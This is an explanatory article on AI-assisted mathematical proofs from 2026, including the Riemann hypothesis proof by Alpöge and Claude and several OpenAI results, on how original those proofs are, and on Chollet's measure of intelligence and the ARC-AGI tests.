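1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

At s = 2, the zeta function equals π²/6, or about 1.645. Leonhard Euler found that multiplying 1/(1 − 1/pˢ) over every prime p gives the function's value at s, which is why the function contains information about primes. Bernhard Riemann extended it to complex numbers, which have the form a + bi, where a is the real part.

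The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. These zeros are easy to find and matter little for counting primes. The other zeros all have real parts between 0 and 1. In 1859 Riemann proposed that their real parts are all exactly 1/2, which would put them on one vertical line. The lowest one above the horizontal axis is at about 1/2 + 14.13i.

Riemann also found a formula for the number of primes up to x. It starts with a smooth estimate and corrects it by adding one wave for each zero. If a zero has real part a, its wave has a height of roughly xᵃ, so the zeros furthest to the right can cause the largest errors. The zeros are symmetrical about the line, so if there were one with real part 0.1, there would be another with real part 0.9. Therefore, if Riemann's hypothesis is true, the primes follow the smooth estimate as closely as the formula allows.

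### August: two-thirds of the zeros

Before the summer of 2026, mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on the critical line. In August, an unreleased version of Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2%. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked it to try to prove the full Riemann hypothesis, which states that all of these zeros lie on the line.

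Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and Claude coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half. Two copies developed the main ideas, and 13 others contributed to them. Thirty found nothing new, 13 checked the arguments, and two helped write the paper. The work took 31 million output tokens, less than a four-thousandth of what OpenAI's agents later used on Navier–Stokes. Anthropic says Sumner's messages were mostly encouragement, such as "keep going". Claude (2026) credits him with posing the problem and guiding the investigation. Two mathematicians at Anthropic then studied the argument and wrote a shorter version, and another employee worked with Claude on a Lean proof.

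The argument combines recent work by four mathematicians with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. It encodes the zeros in a quadratic form, an expression like x² − y² that is positive in some directions and negative in others. Zeros on the line give positive directions, and zeros off it give negative ones. Claude then bounded the number of directions with an inequality that uses totals rather than the individual zeros. A simple inequality of this kind shows that if some numbers add up to 10 and their squares add up to 20, at least five of the numbers are positive, because the square of the sum of the positive ones is at most their number times the sum of their squares.

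Claude's paper puts the limit for a broad class of such arguments at about 68.2%, so this method could not have gone much further. Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. The result also did not improve the guaranteed accuracy of the prime count, because a third of the zeros could still be anywhere in the strip, and a single zero with a real part near 1 would cause a large error.

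### October: an empty strip

In October, OpenAI's model proved in a 199-page paper that no zero has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8, so the proof rules out a quarter of the strip. Earlier results had excluded only a thin region along each edge, which narrowed higher up. The theorem also covers the Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that help to count primes in sequences such as the numbers ending in 7. The result has a Lean proof, in which the theorem's statement is only nine lines long.

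This theorem implies that the error in the estimate of the number of primes up to x is at most roughly x^(7/8), ignoring logarithmic factors. For x = 10¹⁶ that is 10¹⁴, more than a third of the about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ primes in that range. The bound becomes more useful as x grows, because x^(7/8) becomes a smaller share of the number of primes.

### November: the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis itself. For x = 10¹⁶, the proof reduces the bound on the error from 10¹⁴ to 10⁸. Computers have counted the primes up to 10¹⁶, and the smooth estimate is off by about 3.2 million, well within the new bound.

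HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) dates the start of the work to October 6, the day of OpenAI's release, and the breakthrough to November 15, about six weeks later. The next day Alpöge and Claude extended the proof to a form of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about the zeros of Dirichlet L-functions. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told Hindustan Times that the generalized version is "vastly more important". Unwire.hk notes that the proof does not cover broader families of functions.

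Alpöge describes who did what in a four-page note, which thezvi quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He planned to combine two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to a similar situation for the real problem. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him.

The proof descends from Sergei Stepanov's argument for an analogue of the hypothesis that concerns polynomials instead of whole numbers. Stepanov's method counts the solutions of an equation by constructing a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting a fivefold zero as five, so if each solution is a fivefold zero, there can be at most 20 solutions. Differentiation can detect repeated zeros. For example, (x − 1)² and its derivative 2(x − 1) are both zero at x = 1. But whole numbers have no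 derivatives, so it was unclear what could replace repeated zeros in a proof about ordinary primes.

Alpöge and Claude used theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetrical function, called an automorphic form, into another. A chain of these lifts plays the role of the repeated zeros. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting that the chain have √X steps for a weighted count of the primes up to X, or 100 million steps for X = 10¹⁶. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Alpöge acknowledged limited mastery of some of the mathematics, particularly the more complicated automorphic forms.

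By this account, Alpöge largely chose the approach and Claude produced much of the argument. Steven Strogatz of Cornell compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse, in a press report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. Most of the evidence for this division of labour comes from a note by Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude. He admits that he does not understand all of the proof, which makes a large contribution by Claude more credible but does not show how Claude would have done without his direction. An earlier version of Claude had fallen well short in August, when it had only a non-mathematician's encouragement.

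### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge released the proof as 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, without a conventional paper. He mentioned an explanation of more than 250,000 pages but later said the figure was a joke, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. He admitted the Lean code was "full of garbage", although it compiled.

The code was too long for a person to read in a day, so Sutherland compiled every file and ran several independently written checkers. One accepted the proof in about three minutes and another in 28. He also confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so the hypothesis is not hidden among its assumptions. On November 21 the Lean community and the maintainers of its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*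 (2026) reports that two of the checkers have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect argument.

Within about two weeks, Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines of code, less than half a percent of the original, according to thezvi in *AI #196*. The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on November 22. Its rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians before it considers a prize.

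### Masullo's draft

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo appeared online. Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI, aiming for a more general theorem about a family of functions that includes the Dirichlet L-functions. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* reports that he and Brian Conrad of Stanford, his former doctoral supervisor, had planned to spend another year on the manuscript. Conrad said they released it early because people would otherwise conclude that human creativity now requires AI.

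The draft is not yet a proof. Conrad called it credible and without major gaps, but on page 522 Masullo had left himself a note to state and prove the main theorems about where the zeros lie. About eight hours after the draft appeared, Ravi Vakil, the Stanford mathematician who had posted it, added that several people had reported problems they found with the help of AI models. Vakil did not say whether the overall strategy works. If it does, mathematicians would have a second route to the hypothesis, since Conrad says the approach is completely different from that of Alpöge and Claude.

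### Yang–Mills, VP ≠ VNP and matrix multiplication

On October 26, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Physicists had used the theory for decades without such a proof. A committee of five outside experts accepted the result in November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues write that OpenAI did not properly credit the earlier human work that the proof relies on.

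On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture P ≠ NP. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The formulas look almost the same for larger matrices too, but there is a fast way to compute determinants. The proofs show that no method can compute permanents with a number of additions and multiplications that grows no faster than a fixed power of the matrix's size. Both proofs have Lean versions, according to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). OpenAI's models had produced weaker lower bounds for the permanent in August and October.

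The third result concerns the number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices. The school method takes about n³ steps, and decades of research had reduced the exponent to about 2.37. OpenAI's October release lowered it to 9/4, and on November 24 the company published an AI-generated proof that no method can achieve a lower exponent. Andreas Maier notes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) that many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. For n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, the number of steps falls from 10¹² with the school method to 10⁹ with the new one. In practice the constant factors matter a great deal, and nobody has yet found a use for which the new method is faster.

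### The Millennium problems that remain

Three of the seven Millennium problems were still entirely open in late November 2026, along with half of a fourth, according to a Yam News report from that month:

- P versus NP: whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.
- The Hodge conjecture: whether certain features of a shape defined by polynomial equations always come from smaller shapes of the same kind inside it.
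- The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture: whether a function similar to the zeta function reveals how many independent solutions in fractions an elliptic curve has.
- The mass gap: whether the lightest particle in quantum Yang–Mills theory must have a mass greater than zero.

OpenAI has published partial results on the Hodge and Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjectures. Its October release includes a proof of the Hodge conjecture for one class of shapes, the CM abelian varieties. Like the zeta result, that proof did not follow the company's usual procedure of about three hours of computing per problem.

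## Whether the AI proofs contain new ideas

A Lean check establishes that a theorem is true, but someone must read the proof to find out whether it contains a new idea. Terence Tao has pointed out that AI solutions overlap with earlier literature to very different degrees, and Adamczewski and Bloom describe this as a range. At one end, a model reproduces a solution from its training data. Towards the other, it applies or recombines known techniques, sometimes in ways that amount to real research. Epoch AI adds a further step, in which a model develops new theory "from whole cloth" to solve a problem. In mid-2026 Epoch wrote that even the most impressive AI results had so far come from applying known techniques.

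| Place on the range | Example |
|---|---|
| Reproducing a known solution | The ten "solved" Erdős problems of October 2025 |
| Adapting a known argument | Erdős problems 729 and 401, which needed small changes to the proof for 728 |
| Combining known techniques | The disproof of the unit distance conjecture |
| Building new theory | No AI proof that specialists have explained so far |

Placing a proof on this range takes an expert's time. A small tweak that everybody missed can solve a famous problem, and an argument that seems strange may be old work in new notation or from another field. For example, a geometer might have taken the number fields in the unit distance proof for a new idea, but a number theorist would have recognised them immediately.

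### How the unit distance proof combines known methods

In this proof, as in Erdős's grid, each point of the plane is a number, and two points are 1 apart if their difference is at distance 1 from 0. Such differences can be found by dividing a number by its mirror image. The numbers 4 + 7i and 4 − 7i are equally far from 0, so their quotient, (−33 + 56i)/65, is at distance exactly 1 from 0. Doing the same with 8 − i gives (63 − 16i)/65, and the mirror images of these two quotients are also at distance 1 from 0.

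The numbers in some region whose two coordinates are multiples of 1/65 form a grid. Adding one of the four quotients to a grid point gives another grid point exactly 1 away, unless the result falls outside the region. Each point therefore has at least about as many partners at distance 1 as there are quotients.

In number fields of higher degree, the numbers of points and quotients can both grow exponentially with the degree. If a field of degree 2f gives C^f points with c^f partners each, there are about (Cc)^f / 2 pairs. For n points, this is roughly n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ = log c / log C. With C = 1,000 and c = 2, δ would be about 0.1. In the simplified version by Alon and colleagues, c is barely above 1 after allowing for points lost at the edge, and C has more than 10¹⁸ digits, so δ is tiny.

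Most of the parts had earlier uses:

| Ingredient | Earlier use |
|---|---|
| Sorting combinations of prime factors into classes and comparing two in the same class | Ellenberg and Venkatesh, to study the classes themselves |
| Infinite sequences of fields whose grids do not become too sparse | Lenstra, for error-correcting codes; Litsyn and Tsfasman, for sphere packing |
| Making chosen primes split completely in every field of such a sequence | Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, who managed it for infinitely many primes |

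The model added the idea of letting the degree of the field grow without limit in a problem about the plane. Fields of high degree are a natural source of points for codes and sphere packings, which are already high-dimensional, whereas the plane has only two dimensions. The model's working includes the remark that an enormous degree might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples".

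The specialists who wrote about the proof described it similarly but judged its originality differently. Thomas Bloom calls the construction a natural, though highly non-trivial, generalisation of Erdős's. Arul Shankar thinks it shows that models can have "original ingenious ideas". These opinions are compatible if a single good decision about where to use old tools can count as an original idea. That decision could have been more refined, since the model balanced the splitting of many primes against the sparseness of the grid, and Will Sawin noticed after reading the proof that one prime was enough.

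### What specialists recognised in later proofs

Henry Yuen had proved the best earlier version of OpenAI's August result about winning many copies of a quantum game. In 2016 he showed that the chance of winning every copy falls at least as fast as an inverse power of the number of copies, but not that it falls exponentially. For 100 copies, that could be the difference between an upper bound of 1/100 and one of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen writes that the proof starts where his paper stopped and gets past the limits of his strategy with tricks that operator theorists and functional analysts probably know between them. He had only just received the proof and expected to need time to digest it.

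Readers also found much that was familiar in the October result on the Riemann zeta function, which excludes zeros from a quarter of the strip. Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times that the proof uses many things people had toyed with but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. According to Leech and colleagues, the paper proves a new sieve, a tool for estimating how many numbers remain after removing multiples of primes. The paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. Leech and colleagues also quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who was struck that nobody had imagined anyone could prove so strong a result without also getting the full Riemann hypothesis.

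The same release includes a proof about equations with solutions in fractions. Mathematicians could have extended the 1970 result on whole numbers to fractions if they had found a suitable formula that picks out the whole numbers from among the fractions, but nobody had. The model's proof doesn't use such a formula. If the two unconfirmed results it relies on hold up, the model will have succeeded by abandoning the plan that people had been following, which is rather more than carrying out that plan better.

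### The Unique Games proof

So far, the clearest description of a new object in an AI proof comes from Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who has worked on the Unique Games Conjecture since about 2009. Subhash Khot proposed the conjecture in 2002. It concerns systems of equations that each fix the difference between two unknowns, counting in a circle of p numbers. With p = 5, for example, one might have

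x − y = 1, y − z = 1, z − x = 1.

The left sides add up to 0 and the right sides to 3, so no choice of x, y and z satisfies all three equations, although it is easy to satisfy two. If some choice satisfies every equation in a system, one can find such a choice quickly by guessing the value of one unknown and using the equations to work out the others. But the conjecture is that, even if some choice satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies just 1% of them is NP-hard (as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody expects a fast method).

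The conjecture matters because it would identify the best algorithm for every problem of satisfying as many constraints as possible.

Before 2018, every attempt to prove the Unique Games Conjecture had failed, and some people expected a refutation. *New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) reports that a series of papers by Khot, Dor Minzer, Muli Safra and others then got halfway to a proof.

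Proofs of this kind replace each value of an unknown with a long codeword, so that a test can detect inconsistencies by reading a few entries. The two standard codes were the Hadamard code and the Long Code. For a value of three bits, the Hadamard code lists whether the sum of each possible selection of bits is odd or even, which takes 8 entries. The Long Code lists the answer to every possible yes-or-no question about those bits, which takes 256. For ten bits, the Hadamard code has 1,024 entries, while the number of entries in the Long Code is 309 digits long.

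Attempts with both codes got stuck. In her talk abstract, which Aaronson (2026) posted in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, Moshkovitz says the innovation in OpenAI's proof is a new code, "Hadamard with a noise test". This code, which the AI built on a tree, avoids the limitations of the two older codes. Moshkovitz also singles out smaller ingredients that may be useful elsewhere, including a simple quadratic expression that behaves like a linear one.

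Her name for the code suggests that it combines two familiar tools, since computer scientists had long used both the Hadamard code and noise tests, which compare entries at slightly different positions. But specialists knew exactly where the old codes failed and had not found a replacement. The proof is therefore further along the range than the unit distance disproof, whose main ingredients had already been published.

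### The Riemann proof

Tao said in a March 2026 interview that mathematicians prized problems such as the Riemann hypothesis because they were fairly sure a solution would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two unconnected areas (quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). A proof appeared eight months later, and nobody could immediately tell which of the two it contained.

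Keating's first impression was of "completely different ingredients" from those in the October result, but the two that Levent Alpöge names in his note, Stepanov's argument and theta lifts, are both decades old. Alpöge says the new part is the link between them, along with some simple ideas from Fourier analysis that worked in a simplified setting. If specialists confirm this, the proof will fit Tao's description of a new connection better than his description of a new type of mathematics. In the letter quoted by thezvi, Alpöge also writes that the argument contains far more mathematics than he had imagined necessary, and that he expects others to simplify it massively.

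James Maynard of Oxford told Hindustan Times that it was too early to say how much of the proof was a conceptual breakthrough and how much used existing techniques. Kevin Buzzard, who helped to verify the result, said that mathematicians knew the proof was correct but did not know what it was.

Explanations of the proof have since begun to appear. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Anthropic released both a compact Lean version and one of about 300,000 lines that is meant to be readable. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has been writing an account of the ideas with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. Its second version has 265 pages and still lacks readable proofs of several intermediate results.

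### What makes the proofs hard to judge

A long proof by a person can also take years to absorb, but its author can give lectures and answer questions. Other people have had to do this for the Unique Games proof. OpenAI's text was not especially readable, so Moshkovitz spent several weeks on little else, working with Khot, Minzer, Johan Håstad and GPT-6 Astra. Her public lecture lasted three hours and did not reach the analysis that shows why the new code works.

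In early November a startup announced an AI proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much a single variable must influence certain polynomials. Aaronson reported that within days experts had understood the proof and four computer scientists had written an exposition of it, which looked beautiful to him.

Limited access is another obstacle. OpenAI initially gave its 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof only to a committee of physicists, so other specialists could not look for new ideas in it. For most of the October results, the company has published neither prompts nor summaries of the reasoning. For the August results, it supplied a document in which a model reconstructed how each proof came together. Willison (2026) thought this was a decent level of transparency but wanted to see the prompts, and Yuen found the document on his problem "interesting but opaque". Without the prompt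 and the original working, readers cannot tell whether a clever step came from the model, a person or a paper the model had read.

The citations in an AI proof don't show whether the model found the ideas independently. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote about the unit distance proof, notes that if a person leaves out closely related work, colleagues assume that the person did not know it. A language model has in some sense encountered all of that work, so colleagues can't assume the same of ChatGPT, whose paper failed to cite several close precedents.

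For Navier–Stokes, it is unclear which proof to judge. Anders Hansen of Cambridge and two colleagues found mismatches between OpenAI's paper and its Lean code. OpenAI answered that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Anyone who finds a new idea in the paper would therefore have to check separately whether the argument verified in Lean uses it. At a Royal Society meeting in October, Buzzard complained that the companies do only one part of the job.

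### Surprise, later work and earlier failures

While mathematicians are still reading a proof, experts' surprise is the easiest early sign to observe that it might contain something new, but the surprise is often about the result rather than the ideas. The unit distance disproof surprised nearly everyone because they believed the conjecture, yet its methods turned out to be fairly natural. Hardly anybody doubted the Riemann hypothesis, so the shock there was that a proof existed. Calegari's surprise at the October zeta result is likewise compatible with Keating's remark that the ideas were familiar.

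Later work is better evidence that a proof contains new ideas if it uses the proof's technique and not just the theorem, since people can use a theorem without reading its proof. Four other papers in OpenAI's October release cite the zeta result, for instance, but they might have cited it even if its proof contained no new idea. By contrast, people needed only a week to adapt the central technique of the unit distance proof to the sum-product conjecture, as Trefor Bazett of the University of Victoria points out in *A new ‘golden age’ of mathematics may be dawning*.

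Other follow-up work focused on improving the exponent. The day after OpenAI's announcement, someone asked on MathOverflow what the best exponent was, and *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) cites datasets for optimising it that were published by June. This shows interest in the result, but not necessarily that the idea applies more widely.

Sawin also looked at where the technique might fail. A natural next target is the distinct distances problem, which is to find the smallest number of different distances that n points can have. In the unit distance problem, using higher powers of a prime such as 101 can multiply the count by as large a factor as one likes for each degree of the field. In the distinct distances problem, the corresponding gain is only a factor of about 1 + 1/101, or 1%, which is too little to make up for the losses elsewhere. The idea has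 already been applied to one other major problem, but there are serious obstacles to applying it to distinct distances, the closest relative of the unit distance problem.

The failure of earlier attempts seems at first to be the strongest sign. If experts had the same tools and could not solve the problem, the solution must contain something they lacked. For unit distances, though, that something may have been mostly time and willingness. Bloom lists what a mathematician would have needed:

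- to spend a lot of time on the problem
- to try seriously to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed
- to expect something from other number fields
- to know enough class field theory to finish the argument

If one mathematician in five met each condition, and the conditions were independent, only one in 625 would meet all four. Jacob Tsimerman came close. He looked for a counterexample in number fields of bounded degree and found none. He also thought of letting the degree grow, but he found it a "very scary dynamic" that takes a lot of time and often fails. Wood believes that the experts who wrote about the proof would have found a counterexample if somebody had assembled them to look for one, but nobody had a reason to do so.

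A second AI system's result supports this view. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a multi-agent system that used Gemini 3.1 Pro to work on the problem without internet access. After 15 rounds of exploration, it produced a 22-page draft with the same central structure as OpenAI's proof. Gemini 3.1 Pro was in use before the disproof came out, so it could hardly have learned the answer in training. However, the people who ran it knew the conjecture was false, and the draft is weaker evidence than a checked proof. Still, if two different models reached the same combination, it was probably not far from the existing literature.

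Earlier failures are stronger evidence of a new idea in the case of Unique Games. Specialists had worked on that conjecture for over two decades, many of them trying to prove it, and they could describe where each approach failed, so neglect does not explain why they had no better code.

### Is human mathematics any different?

Many mathematicians would reply that people also mostly recombine existing ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom observe that solutions to open problems often combine existing techniques, even when the combination is new. Daniel Litt compares the unit distance proof to Zeev Dvir's proof of the finite field Kakeya conjecture and Hao Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture. Both are clever arguments by people that settled well-known problems, and mathematicians don't think less of them for being short.

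The work behind the Navier–Stokes proof was also gradual. Diego Córdoba told Quanta Magazine that ten years ago nobody believed a fluid with viscosity could blow up. Opinion had begun to shift after 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo presented the first serious case for a blow-up in a fluid without viscosity, inside a cylinder whose two halves spin in opposite directions. Like each of these human steps, the AI proof built on the work before it.

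The reply is a good answer to anyone who dismisses an AI proof because its parts are old, but it doesn't show that all recombination is equally deep. Timothy Gowers compares the unit distance proof with Larry Guth and Nets Katz's work on distinct distances, which brought unexpected tools into geometry and led to solutions of many other problems. He suspects that an expert would need considerably more hints to rediscover Guth and Katz's proof than the unit distance proof. But he admires their proof for having several surprising ideas with non-obvious connections to the problem, so by his own account the two proofs differ in degree.

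Gowers suspected in May that AI had an advantage on problems that require broad knowledge and patience and whose proofs need few hints. He was relieved that the result was a counterexample rather than a proof. That relief looks less justified since the October release, in which only 78 of the 372 families of results (21%) are counterexamples.

People are still ahead of AI in building theories. Class field theory, automorphic forms and the theory of error-correcting codes all came from people, and the AI proofs draw on them. *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (Kasirzadeh, 2026) contrasts progress as working through a checklist of problems that people have designated as major with progress as an open-ended process whose direction depends on human purposes and experience. Nearly all the evidence about AI comes from listed problems. Solving one doesn't require a new theory if existing ones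 are enough, so the lack of new theory in the AI proofs may reflect the task as much as the model. In May, Gowers guessed that AI would soon reach a high level at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions too.

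## New problems outside mathematics

The best-known case for judging a system by new problems is François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). It distinguishes skill, which is how well a system does a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires new skills. Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests based on his ideas.

In people, skill is a fair sign of intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have used some general ability to learn it. But a chess program may owe its strength to rules that programmers wrote, or to millions of practice games. Chollet argues that developers can reach any level of skill on a fixed task by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data, so a high score on that task is weak evidence of how the system would do on a different one. On this view, a proof of a hard theorem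 is evidence of skill, but how much intelligence it shows depends on how much mathematics the model had read and practised beforehand.

Chollet ranks systems by how far they can get from what they already know:

- No generalization: a program plays noughts and crosses by working through every possible game, so nothing can surprise it.
- Local generalization: a program that has learned to tell cats from dogs does so in photographs it has not seen.
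- Broad generalization: a robot makes coffee in a stranger's kitchen, coping with situations its makers did not foresee.
- Extreme generalization: a system handles entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with anything it has met. Chollet's only sure example in 2019 was living things, above all people.

A task can also be new to a system but not to its developers. This year's olympiad problems are new to a model, but its developers know what olympiad problems look like and can train the model for them. Chollet wants tests with tasks that are new to both the system and its developers.

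### Chollet's measure

In words, Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalizing. In simplified form, each task contributes

skill × generalization difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

and the measure is the average over all the tasks, weighted by how much one values each.

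The last three quantities are shares of a program's length. Suppose the shortest program that does a task well is 1,000 bits long. Prior knowledge is the share of those bits that the system effectively contains before it starts. Experience is the relevant new information it receives in training, as a share of the same 1,000 bits. Generalization difficulty is the share that would still be missing from the untrained system combined with the shortest program that handles every training example perfectly.

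For example, suppose systems A and B both start with 200 of the 1,000 bits, and the training examples supply another 300. The remaining 500 bits deal with situations that the examples don't cover, so the generalization difficulty is 0.5. Both systems reach a skill of 0.9. A absorbs the examples the first time, but B has to go through them six times before it learns anything. Chollet counts information as experience as long as it is new to the learner, so B's experience is six times A's.

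| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Generalization difficulty | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Prior knowledge | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Experience | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Result | 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.5 / 2.0 = 0.225 |

An ordinary test would rank the two systems equally, while Chollet's measure rates A four times as high. If programmers had written the whole solution into a third system, its generalization difficulty and its result would both be 0, however well it performed.

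Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. Chollet offers the formula as a guide to designing tests, not as the one true definition of intelligence. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that intelligence in the everyday sense is only efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it.

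### The ARC puzzles

Chollet built a test on these principles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. It has 1,000 puzzles, 200 of them private. Each puzzle shows an average of about three pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the input grid into the output grid in every pair. The solver has to work out the rule and draw the output for a new input. A grid has at most 30 by 30 squares and ten colours, and an answer counts only if every square is right.

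The puzzles avoid words, symbols and facts that people learn from their culture. They assume only ideas that some psychologists consider innate: that objects hold together and persist, that agents pursue goals, and the basics of counting and geometry.

In one of Chollet's samples, a red object moves towards a blue one. Here is a version with a single row, where R is a red square, B a blue one and a dot an empty one:

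| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | R · · · B | · · · R B |
| Example 2 | B · · R · | B R · · · |
| Question | · R R · · · B | ? |

The first example fits several rules, such as "move red three squares to the right". In the second, red moves two squares to the left, which rules that one out. "Move red towards blue until they touch" fits both. In the question, red covers two squares for the first time. A solver who sees them as one object answers · · · · R R B, while one who sees two separate pieces might move only the nearer one and answer · R · · · R B. Both answers are consistent with the examples, so the solver needs the idea that touching squares of the same colour belong together.

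### Five years of low scores

People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from ARC-AGI-1, but the puzzles were much harder for programs. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes a 2020 contest in which the best of 913 teams solved about 20% of the puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written grid operations. Making language models bigger did not raise scores much, but a preview version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved nearly 80% in December 2024, at a far higher cost than other models.

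By then ARC Prize had doubts about its own test, conceding that a large share of the puzzles could be solved by one kind of method and carried little information about general intelligence. In March 2025 it released ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format but uses rules that take several steps to work out. More than 400 people with no training tried the new puzzles, taking about five minutes per puzzle.

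Scores fell sharply on version 2. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* reports that in August 2025 GPT-5 solved 65.7% of version 1, at 51 cents a puzzle, but only 9.9% of version 2, at 73 cents. Grok 4 solved about 16% of version 2, at $2 to $4 a puzzle. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the winner of that year's contest, a small specialised system from a team at NVIDIA, solved 24% at about 20 cents a puzzle. Cost matters because Chollet's theory is about efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the methods, finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000.

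Version 2 lasted little more than a year. The late-2026 scores for the first two versions below come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Version | Released | Typical human effort | Early AI score | Best score in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2019 | 30 seconds | 20% (2020) | 98.5% |
| 2 | March 2025 | 5 minutes | 24% (2025 contest) | 95.8% |
| 3 | March 2026 | up to 20 minutes | under 1% (at launch) | 81% or 100%, depending on the settings |

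Small teams caught up as well. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four contest entries passed the grand prize threshold of 85% on the private puzzles of version 2. *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026) confirms the winning score of Yi-Chia Chen’s system, which ran without an internet connection.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. An open problem in mathematics, by contrast, has a clear goal from the start, and a proof checker can confirm that a solver has reached it.

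The score depends on the number of actions. If a typical successful person needs 10 actions to finish a level and the model needs 20, the model gets (10/20)², or 25%, for that level. With 100 actions it would get 1%. Trying keys at random lowers the score, but thinking doesn't, because it isn't counted as an action. Later levels count for more, and in a game with five levels the first is worth only 1/15 of the total. A model that finished just the first level of every game, as efficiently as a person, would score about 7%. At launch no leading model reached 1%, so they were mostly failing the first level, which serves as a tutorial.

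The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, but this figure describes people as a group, not the average person. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation accepted the game if at least two of them finished every level. The figure is therefore closer to pass@k than to pass@1.

In May, the foundation examined 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to find out why they failed. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes how the models mistook new games for old ones, such as Tetris or Pong. GPT-5.5 mistook one game for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, and wasted actions as a result. In another game, Opus worked out within six moves that one key turned a bucket and another poured paint, but never combined these facts into a plan.

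GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the games in the same month that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, with hints, reproduced the unit distance disproof. In July, Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that it was remarkable for a model that could work on Erdős's problems to score only 7.8% on games that people find fairly easy. At that point, success in mathematics clearly did not bring success at unfamiliar games.

The gap closed within two months. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in late July, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on another in September. In the better run, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. It wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the game's state.

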